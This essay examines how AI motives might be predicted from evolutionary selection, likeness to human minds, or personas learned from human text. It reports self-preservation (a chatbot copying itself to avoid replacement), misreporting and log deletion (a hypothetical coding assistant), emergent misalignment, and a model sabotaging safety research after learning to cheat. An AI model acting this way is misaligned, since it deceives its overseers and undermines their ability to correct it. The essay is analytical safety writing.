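# Shared selection pressures and shared psychology as grounds for predicting AI motives

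## The question, and how minds and models are shaped

AI systems now write software, make plans and act on computers with little supervision, so the people who build, study or regulate them want to predict what they will pursue. Attempts to predict the motives of machines go back to the nineteenth century, and most of them compare machines with living things. One version of the comparison is that an AI will want what people want because its mind resembles a human mind. The other is that evolution and AI training both keep whatever works, so they should produce some of the same traits.

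The prediction that a capable AI will deceive people to protect itself can rest on either shared psychology or shared selection pressures. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, quotes a version of each argument. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server on learning that it would be replaced, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that evolution has shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". Treating these remarks as arguments may be reading too much into a line from a lecture, but Hinton's implies that an AI would deceive because people would, and Harari's that it would deceive because deception works. The essay is sceptical of both men and points out that the researchers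 in Hinton's example had ordered the chatbot to achieve its goal at all cost. When the essay's writer asked Hinton, he gave a reason that doesn't depend on AI resembling people, which is that an agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it has to survive to reach its goals.

"People would" is a shared-psychology inference, a prediction about an AI's motives based on the assumption that its mind resembles a human one. "Deceiving works" is a shared-selection inference, based on the assumption that the AI's training or its market favours the same traits that evolution did.

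The difference matters because the two grounds predict different traits. People who lie to save themselves also fear death, feel guilt, and resent whoever threatened them, so if we expect an AI to lie because it resembles us, we should expect it to share many of these traits. Shared selection pressures support a shorter and possibly odder list. They give no reason to expect guilt unless selection favors it, and they may predict habits that no human has, such as a knack for pleasing an automated grader. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), illustrates how selection could produce familiar motives without kinship. An intelligent alien with no ancestor in common with us might well care about food, injury, predators and offspring because it evolved. If its species were social, it might also show in-group loyalty and resent free-riders. Bostrom adds that an artificial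 mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

Different evidence also counts against each ground. If researchers showed that nothing inside a model resembles fear or concern for itself, that would seriously weaken "people would", the argument from likeness. It would not affect "deceiving works", since any mechanism that produces the rewarded behaviour will do. If the training records showed that graders caught nearly every lie and marked it down, "deceiving works" would lose its premise. That finding would weaken "people would" much less, although its effect would depend on how much human-like lying had survived the training.

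A third ground for predicting AI motives, which the older debates did not have, is that language models learn from human text. A model that has learned to predict what people write may have learned, along with grammar and facts, to reproduce the motives people describe and the motives behind their writing.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how much they survive and reproduce. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

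1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations (fitness is heritable).

As long as these conditions hold, the population will evolve. Inheritance can be cultural rather than genetic, provided that fitness correlates between parent and offspring. Selection also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population grows, and selection has occurred without competition.

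The simplest case of selection that Lewontin reviews involves RNA molecules rather than organisms. Spiegelman and colleagues mixed an enzyme that copies RNA with the raw materials for making it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original. If one molecule of each kept doubling at those rates, after 41 minutes there would be about 1,450 mutants for every copy of the original. Without the chemical, both types double every minute, so their proportions don't change. The mutant has an advantage only when the chemical is present, so a prediction based on selection is incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

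Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gets from molecules to motives with the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an inner mechanism that rejects a bad action before the action can kill the animal. An animal can spit out a bitter berry without knowing anything about poison, because individuals that disliked the taste were more likely to survive and become its ancestors. The dislike is a drive in the sense that matters for the comparison with AI, a built-in motive that operates whether or not the agent knows what it is good for.

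### How training shapes a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a modern AI model as a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Nobody writes the model's behaviour out as rules; training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights or parameters, when the model makes mistakes.

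The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error. In symbols:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of parameters and L is the error. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the minus sign points the step the opposite way, and η sets the step's length. A language model's error comes from predicting the next token, often a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to every candidate, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6. Each step shifts the parameters so that the model assigns slightly higher probabilities to the words people actually wrote.

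Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run this procedure over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in a suitable voice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent character, describes this as an ability to play different characters by predicting what each might say. In post-training, developers teach the model one character, a helpful assistant that follows instructions, and train it to carry out tasks. Some of this work is further imitation, on conversations the developers have chosen, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning.

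Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced actions scored with high reward. The model tries something, a scoring process returns a number, and the parameters move accordingly. In the simplest version the update is

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. A positive reward makes the action more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less so. The arithmetic is close kin to gradient descent in pretraining. What has changed is the standard of success: in pretraining the model has to match what somebody wrote, while in reinforcement learning it has to score. The score may come from human preferences between answers, or from an automatic check, for instance whether a program runs or a sum comes out right.

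*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay, gives the example of a robot whose network contains a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when trash is nearby. If grabbing trash leads to high reward, training gives that circuit more influence over behaviour. No engineer needs to have designed the circuit or know it exists. The training update also has no term for why an action scored well, so if an answer earned its reward by misleading the grader, the update strengthens whatever produced it.

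Pretraining therefore bears mainly on shared psychology, because it is the stage where models learn from human text. Reinforcement learning is the most obvious basis for an inference from shared selection pressures, because behaviour that scores well gains influence at the expense of behaviour that does not. Anthropic's *persona selection model* notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the company expects it to keep growing. The paper leaves open whether longer post-training will make models less like the characters they learned from text. If it does, a ground that predicts the motives of one generation of models well may be less reliable for the next.

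### Goals and motives

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom, who calls terminal goals "final goals", gives the example of filing a tax return. Nearly everyone files one because not filing causes trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, not because humans have a drive to fill out tax forms.

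The same behaviour can thus have quite different sources, and the prediction about deception is ambiguous in this way. The AI deceives people to protect itself, so the deception is instrumental. But protecting itself might be a terminal goal, as survival seems at least partly to be for humans, or it might also be instrumental, a way of staying around to finish a task. (Bostrom argues that survival helps with so many terminal goals that agents with very different ones would tend to seek it.) An AI that protects itself only to finish a task loses that reason once the task is done or the developers withdraw it, whereas an AI that values survival for its own sake still has a reason to protect itself.

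Whether a machine can want anything depends on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that even in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some, whether or not she has pleasant thoughts about it. The reference to belief excludes tics. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't desire to, because she isn't disposed to do whatever she believes would make her stutter more. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure or to seeing something as good. Galen Strawson, a defender of the pleasure theory, holds that desiring anything requires consciousness.

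In this report, a motive is a disposition that predicts an agent's choices across situations. This definition follows action theory and makes no claim about whether the agent has conscious experience. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats the claim that an AI has a motivation as a model of its inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. This doesn't assume that any part of the AI's internal machinery looks like a motivation.

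"Across situations" is the hardest condition to meet. A coding assistant might report a failed test as passed. One such report is weak evidence of a motive, since it might be a slip or a phrase copied from the training data. But suppose it also deletes the log when it can, blames the testing tool when it can't, and reports failures accurately whenever the user is bound to find out anyway. Then knowing that it conceals its failures lets us predict what it will do in settings nobody has tried, and it has a motive in this sense. A motive need not produce the same behaviour everywhere. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about character, noting that someone may write formally at work and casually to friends while the way they respond to each situation stays constant.

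The definition is permissive. It counts an assistant that reliably does whatever its user asks as having a motive, namely to do what the user asks. Heylighen, who defines values as "systematic preferences", would resist calling that the AI's own goal, because it comes from the user's prompt and not from any autonomous drive. This objection concerns where the motive comes from, so someone who holds it can still accept that the assistant reliably behaves this way.

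### From Butler to Zador and LeCun

The argument is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler, signing as "Cellarius", sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler proposed that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants, and predicted that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world". People would be to them what horses and dogs are to people, but the machines would have no jealousy, avarice or ambition. Butler reasoned from selection but not from human psychology, so he predicted that machines would gain supremacy without wanting it, because people would keep improving them and come to depend on them.

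The modern exchange dates from September 2019, when the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as primates. In their view, intelligence is a means, like horns or claws, and supplies no goal. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, they wrote, but AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they had no need to evolve such instincts and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. As evidence that intelligence and dominance do not always go together in nature, Zador and LeCun cited female Asian elephants, which live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone.

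The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the comment threads on LeCun's post about the article, which are preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He objected that a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun answered that this would matter only if people clever enough to build such machines were foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. Neither persuaded the other, and the original position still has defenders. Heylighen, for example, argued in 2026 that language models lack the intrinsic motivation for self-preservation or dominance that living things have.

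In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich describe the complaint behind Zador and LeCun's article as a charge of anthropomorphism, or more fittingly "biomorphism", since the supposed mistake is to attribute to machines traits that belong to evolved creatures generally. They distinguish two replies. Russell's is that survival is useful for almost any goal. The other rejects the premise that AI stands outside natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive economy will vary, differ in fitness and pass on their features, and so meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

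## Arguing from likeness to human minds

In premises, the shared-psychology inference runs:

1. Humans in a certain situation want X.
2. The AI resembles humans in whatever makes them want X.
3. So in that situation the AI will want X.

The claim about humans, for instance that people don't want to die, is usually easy to accept. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that an AI resembles humans, and an AI can easily resemble them in the wrong respect. A chatbot writes like a person, but to predict that it will fear death, we need to know whether it shares whatever makes people fear death. Fluent writing may have little to do with that.

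One prediction is that AI systems will resent having worked for us without pay and will turn on us. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the reasoning behind this prediction, although both authors think superintelligent AI is likely to wipe out humanity. People who work unpaid do become resentful, but they have neural circuitry for vengefulness and fairness, and a machine can be highly intelligent without it. The prediction assumes that an AI that resembles us in intelligence also resembles us in that circuitry.

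In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Elliott Sober (2000) asks when anyone may extrapolate from one mind to another. A man who drinks water because he is thirsty can sensibly suppose that other people do too. If he walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, he would be silly to suppose that everyone else on the street is there for the same reason. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is sensible. More introspection doesn't help either. Sober compares introspection to drawing balls from an urn. A thousand draws are no evidence about a second urn if the two are independent, but a few may be strong evidence if something connects them. The resemblance premise claims that such a connection exists between minds, and shared behaviour alone can't establish it.

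### Why the inference works between people

The connection between two people is a common gene pool. Yudkowsky (2006), a writer on AI risk, made the argument in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the population, or 1 in 1,024, will have the whole working adaptation. A gene that is useful only alongside nine others therefore has almost no selective advantage while the others are uncommon. Complex machinery has to evolve piece by piece, with each gene becoming nearly universal before selection can favor the next one that depends on it. By the time the machinery is complex, practically every member of the species has it. All robins have wings, for example, though their feathers vary in smoothness.

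If joy, anger and fear depend on machinery of this kind, nearly everyone has them, and we can often predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. Yudkowsky adds that humans evolved to predict one another this way because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human. On this account, empathy is more accurate the more similar the predictor is to the one being predicted. It works better for fear than for food preferences, because people share the machinery of fear but vary a good deal in their tastes.

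Biology allows more variation than the arithmetic suggests. When Yudkowsky restated the argument in a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, one commenter replied that a new gene can spread even if only a fifth of the population carries the gene it depends on, provided the new gene does no harm to everyone else. Selection for it is then five times weaker, which may still be enough. Some variants also do best while they are rare, so selection can preserve a mixture. These objections allow for real differences in temperament, but they hardly weaken the claim that almost everyone has fear and anger.

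Yudkowsky notes in the same discussion that the rule doesn't hold for human artefacts, because designers can change many parts at once. The mechanism that keeps humans alike therefore gives us no reason to expect two AI systems to be alike, let alone an AI and a human.

### From people to apes

Humans and chimpanzees don't share a gene pool. Their likeness comes from common ancestry. Two lineages share a homologous trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor. A convergent trait arises independently in different lineages because it solves the same problem. Human and octopus eyes are a standard example of convergence. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (2018) describes them as working similarly by different physiological means.

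Sober uses homology to justify some inferences from humans to other animals. Suppose that humans and another species both cry out and pull away from whatever is injuring them, and that humans do so because they are in pain. The other species might also feel pain, or a different mechanism might produce the same behaviour. Suppose too that a remote ancestor had neither the behaviour nor either mechanism. Pain in both species would then require only one evolutionary change, since it could have arisen once and passed down both lines, whereas different mechanisms would require at least two. Biologists who reconstruct family trees commonly prefer the hypothesis that requires the fewest changes, a rule known as cladistic parsimony. In this case, that is the hypothesis that both species feel pain.

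The argument fails if the behaviour isn't homologous. When the family tree indicates that the behaviour evolved twice, there are two changes to explain whichever mechanism the other species has, so parsimony favours neither mechanism. Sober's example is "slave-making" in ants, which gives us no reason to credit ants with the psychology of human slavers. The argument also weakens if we find that the two species produce the behaviour with different neural machinery. Both might still have the same mental state, but assuming that they do no longer gives the simpler evolutionary history.

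Parsimony matters to Sober because, in problems like this one, it tracks probability. Call the human mechanism M and the alternative A. Sober assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, that no outcome is certain, and that lineages evolve independently once they split. It follows that

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A)

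We are more likely to find M in ourselves if the other species has M than if it has A, so finding M in ourselves is evidence that the other species has M.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on shared ancestry. Suppose the common ancestor was equally likely to have had M or A, and each lineage has a 90% chance of ending up with the ancestor's mechanism. Before we look at humans, the chance that chimpanzees have M is 50%. Learning that humans have M raises it to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the lineages have been apart for so long that each has only a 60% chance of matching the ancestor, the same discovery raises it only to 52%.

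In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) warned against refusing this kind of inference. He coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals or the animal-like characteristics of humans. The year before, a gorilla named Binti Jua had picked up a three-year-old boy who fell into the primate exhibit at Brookfield Zoo, cradled him, and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct was confused, noting that people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal replied that nobody raises such doubts when a person rescues an injured dog. He also doubted that a gorilla with her own infant on her back had mistaken a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla. He argued that if two closely related species act alike, the mental processes behind their actions are probably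 alike too.

"Probably" may be too strong, because a probability can rise a good deal and still be low. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees that de Waal's hypothesis is more parsimonious but accepts only the more modest claim that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it.

De Waal uses likeness to humans as a source of ideas to test, and he doesn't treat it as proof either. A rhesus monkey's grin signals submission, though it looks like delight to us, and a chimpanzee that runs grunting towards another may be greeting it. An observer who suspects chimpanzees of giving false alarms to distract others from stolen food can work out what evidence would show deception and then look for it.

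### Four cases

The **chimpanzee** is the most favourable of the four cases, since it is one of our two closest living relatives and its senses are much like ours. But particular motives don't always carry over between close relatives. Humans sometimes kill members of other groups, and chimpanzees do too, though infrequently. Predicting the same hostility to outsiders in bonobos, our other closest relative, would have overestimated it, since bonobos often associate with outsiders for long periods. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, published in March 2026, shows that their encounters can turn deadly, but describes intense aggression among them as occasional and rarer than in chimpanzees. Another paper from that month gives its main finding in its title, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*. Together, the papers suggest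 that a broad disposition such as aggression may be safer to extrapolate than its targets.

Ancestry gives much less support for inferring an octopus's motives from ours. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026), the last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago. Octopuses use tools, solve problems and sometimes play, but they evolved these abilities independently of us. Sober's count of evolutionary changes is therefore the same whether or not their motives match ours, and we can't infer that an octopus plays for the reasons a child does. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) goes further and argues that projecting our minds onto other species is uninformative, because an animal's body and surroundings determine how it learns and what it knows. That seems too sweeping for apes,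 but it is reasonable for an animal whose nervous system is structured so differently from ours.

Convergence does support a different prediction about the octopus. If two lineages face the same problem, selection may give both a solution, as it did with eyes. We can expect an octopus to avoid injury because an animal that didn't would leave fewer descendants. This inference from shared selection pressures predicts what the motive achieves, but not that it works or feels like ours. It also depends on the problem being shared. Octopuses are mostly solitary, so even a clever octopus has little use for loyalty to a group.

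An **evolved alien** shares no ancestor with us. Sober says that we then lose the genealogical justification for extrapolating from ourselves, and speculates that there is no other justification. We would have to study the alien's behaviour and ask what best explains it. Bostrom's imagined social alien, loyal to its group and resentful of free-riders, is compatible with Sober's view. It has those motives because it evolved, and the reasoning doesn't depend on its mind resembling ours.

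Yudkowsky uses old science-fiction magazine covers to show how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of reasoning. Some of these covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Selection gives us reason to expect that an alien that reproduces sexually will be attracted to something, most likely others of its own kind. We would expect it to be attracted to women only if we assumed that its mind was like the illustrator's. Yudkowsky imagines the illustrator replying that advanced aliens would see that human skin is softer and re-engineer themselves to prefer it. That reply assumes that the aliens would want to prefer soft skin, so it still attributes a human taste to them.

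The last case is an **AI trained with no human data**, perhaps one that learned by trial and error in a simulated world. It has no ancestor in common with us and has read nothing we wrote, and it needn't have faced hunger, predators or rivals. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's only terminal goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like that than one with humanlike values. But the claim that an AI need not share the alien's concerns is only about what is possible. If the simulated world contained rivals and allies, training might well produce something that worked like loyalty. We would expect it because of the training, and we couldn't infer its form from human loyalty.

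Chess offers a real example of humanlike behaviour without the human motive. In 1996 the world champion Garry Kasparov watched IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrifice a pawn and thought it "a wonderful and extremely human move". A person who played like that would almost certainly love chess or badly want to win. Deep Blue found its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions. People understood its code in detail, so the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement can say confidently that it had no passion for the game. In Sober's terms, Deep Blue produced the same behaviour by mechanism A.

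### Independence is also a factual claim

The alien and the AI share no ancestry with us. This removes one reason to expect their motives to be like ours, but it gives no reason to expect them to be different. In the worked example, common ancestry raised the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 82%. Without common ancestry or any other connection between the two minds, the probability stays at 50%. Sober makes the same point against sceptics about other minds. He argues that the claim that two urns are independent is a factual claim, just like the claim that they are correlated, and needs evidence too.

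The result then depends heavily on the starting probability, and 50% was only an illustration. Yudkowsky would start far lower. He thinks the space of possible minds is so large that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, and he concludes that this "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". A low starting point seems right for an intricate trait such as human guilt, because many minds could do without it and a mind is unlikely to acquire all the parts of guilt by luck. But we can't infer from the size of the space which minds developers will build or training will produce. If a task can be done in only a few ways, even unrelated minds may end up doing it similarly.

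People also go wrong by assuming that machines must differ from humans. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement uses "mechanomorphism" for the habit of expecting any machine to be cold, rigid and blind to context. Kasparov declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, and lost a match to Deep Blue eight years later. Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identifies a related bias in the study of language models, which is to deny that a model's strategy is genuinely competent because humans do the task another way. Both errors concern ability more than motive, but it would be the same mistake to argue that an AI can't want something because it lacks the human mechanism for wanting it.

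Sober turns the problem of other minds into one of "searching out common causes", and a shared ancestor is only one kind of common cause. Unrelated students of the same teacher resemble each other if students take after their teachers. Bostrom allows that an AI copied in detail from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. Language models have another possible link with us, since they learn from human writing.

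## Human text as a source of human motives

What people write depends on what they want, so a language model may have to learn something about those wants to predict human writing accurately. That would connect the two urns in Sober's comparison without relying on evolution.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by one of Anthropic's base models. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that had learned only grammar and vocabulary might just as easily have had him write a glowing one. To assign the lukewarm reference a higher probability, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Gradient descent favours parameters that represent these things because doing so reduces prediction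 error.

A model can represent a motive without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. A base model can write Linda as readily as David, so to predict what an AI system will do, we need some reason to think that one of these characters ends up controlling its behavior.

### The persona selection model

In pretraining, a model learns to play characters, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call personas. These include real people, fictional people and AI systems. They argue that post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, and that its traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They acknowledge that the idea is older than their paper, in which they set out to name it and collect the evidence.

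One strict version treats post-training as Bayesian updating. Let c be a character that the model can simulate, with prior probability P(c) of being the one who is speaking. After the model has trained on giving answer y to prompt x,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Training a language model to give a particular answer makes it more likely to behave like the characters who would probably have given that answer, and less like others. A developer choosing training examples should therefore ask what sort of person would give each answer, as well as whether the answer is good.

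The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave broadly. In the original case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world. According to the updating account, the training made a malicious Assistant more probable because someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. Harmless training can generalize in the same way. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

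If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the broad misalignment doesn't appear, even though the answers are the same. A helpful programmer would also write insecure code when asked to, so training on it no longer favours the malicious character. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. The company saw the same pattern in its own model, Claude. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and talk of world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating prevented the talk of domination. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the experiment used real production training environments, which partly answers the suspicion that such results are contrived.

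However, the explanation came after the result. In a discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the theory could equally have explained a model that learned to write insecure code and stayed friendly, because most people who write such code are well-meaning and badly taught. One of the paper's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the model fills in only a few lines of code and those lines always contain a vulnerability.

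The repetition matters a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 200 to 1, and that a careless programmer leaves a vulnerability in a tenth of tasks while a malicious one plants it in half. After one insecure answer, carelessness is still 40 times as likely as malice. But each further insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by five, so after four of them malice is about three times as likely. The commenter's base rates would therefore be decisive for a single example but could be irrelevant over thousands. The same arithmetic implies that thousands of examples should make the model almost certain of malice, but the author notes that broadly malicious behaviour remains rare in these models, though more common than before. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong. The commenter is also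 right that predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

Models also describe themselves as human without being trained to. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". This is weak evidence of a persona, because articles about sugar use the same phrases and the model could be copying them. Copying does not as easily explain the behaviour of another Claude model, which was in charge of some vending machines. It promised to bring a customer's order itself, and described its outfit as a navy blazer with a red tie.

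Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Researchers can find features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and strengthen them to see how the model's behavior changes. Features for secrecy and sarcasm are active when a model processes text in which people are secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening those features during a conversation made the Assistant secretive or sarcastic too. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model seems to use the same mechanism to represent bad people in text and to behave badly itself. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, in which case inherited features would be overrepresented among those researchers find.

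### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour comes from the Assistant character, and they describe a range of views. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a role, so it could stop. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the character.

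An intermediate possibility is that post-training teaches the network a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The system misleads its users either way, but in the second case people who looked for a dishonest character wouldn't find one.

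An experiment with coin flips counts against the purest operating-system view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user says they will give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. They had the model continue the message as the user, not as the Assistant, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. Perhaps the network itself had acquired those preferences, or the Assistant's traits carry over into whatever the model writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

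The theory also has to explain behaviour that isn't humanlike. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to poor execution, as when an actor given contradictory stage directions gives a muddled performance. That is plausible for slips in arithmetic, but if poor execution can explain every strange behaviour, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

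### The inference from likeness on a new basis

If the persona selection model is even roughly right, the shared-psychology inference has a new defence of its weakest premise:

1. In human writing, characters in a certain situation want X.
2. The Assistant is a character that the model learned largely from human writing.
3. So in that situation the Assistant will probably act as though it wants X.

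The prediction that AI systems will resent unpaid work is more plausible if their motives come from human text, because a model that has learned how mistreated people behave may not need the neural circuitry that Yudkowsky and Soares pointed to. Marks and colleagues suggest that if the Assistant believes humans have mistreated it, the model might portray the Assistant as resentful, and might then sabotage its developer. They had not seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards Anthropic, although it had expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

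Shared psychology also predicts traits that nothing selected for. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seem to get worse when it does. This panic earns no reward and doesn't help with any goal the model might have in the game, so arguments from selection or useful subgoals would not have led us to expect it. But people do panic when a game is going badly. The model's panic looks like a by-product of skill at predicting people, which training did select for.

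The first premise is about characters in writing, who aren't a fair sample of humanity and sometimes aren't human. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model gave the goal as "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The researchers' wording strongly prompted the model to name a secret goal, so the completion is poor evidence that Claude had one and better evidence that a model asked to supply a motive for an AI will draw on stories about AI.

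Those stories can affect how an AI behaves as well as how it talks. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which increasing the share of pretraining text about AI systems behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI made it behave better. This is stronger evidence than the paperclip example because the researchers changed the text and the behaviour changed as a result.

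A test of how models choose goals is less favourable to the inference. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models and people differed in which goals they chose to practise, and instructing the models to act as human participants barely reduced the difference. In a second kind of task, most models again differed from people, for instance in how long they persisted with a goal, although Gemini 2.5 Pro showed biases similar to those of humans. Models may differ from people in these tasks because people write much more about what they want than about how they divide their attention in a learning exercise. If so, models should most reliably inherit the motives that people often put into words.

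### Amodei's argument against first principles

Amodei uses inherited personas to argue against a well-known prediction that AI will seek power. As he summarises it, developers train an AI to achieve many goals in many environments. Gaining power helps with nearly all of these goals, so the AI learns to seek power in general, and eventually does so at humanity's expense. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for definitive proof. He thinks it assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal in a clean, calculating way, whereas real models are "vastly more psychologically complex". They inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining, and post-training is thought to select among these more than it creates a new goal. Post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

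Amodei thinks models could still be dangerous. A model that has absorbed science fiction about AI rebellions might come to expect itself to rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve extinction for eating animals, or it might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. Power-seeking could also be part of a persona, since some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to accomplish. Amodei therefore thinks we can predict a model's motives better by studying the characters it has absorbed than by working out what an ideal planner would do.

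In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi replied that Amodei had attacked a straw man. The reply quotes Yudkowsky, who says that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, and that writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. This answers the complaint about a single goal but not the one about clean calculation, to which inherited personas are more relevant. Most people want many things that power would help them get, but few organise their lives around gaining power.

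thezvi has an answer to this too. Psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations, so a sufficiently advanced AI should "get over it" and act close to optimally, as humans do when they become advanced enough in a particular field. The comparison with experts supports only part of this. A chess grandmaster plays far more optimally than a beginner, but mastering chess doesn't simplify what the grandmaster wants away from the board. Amodei's argument is therefore more convincing for models whose motives still come mainly from pretraining than for every AI that might follow them.

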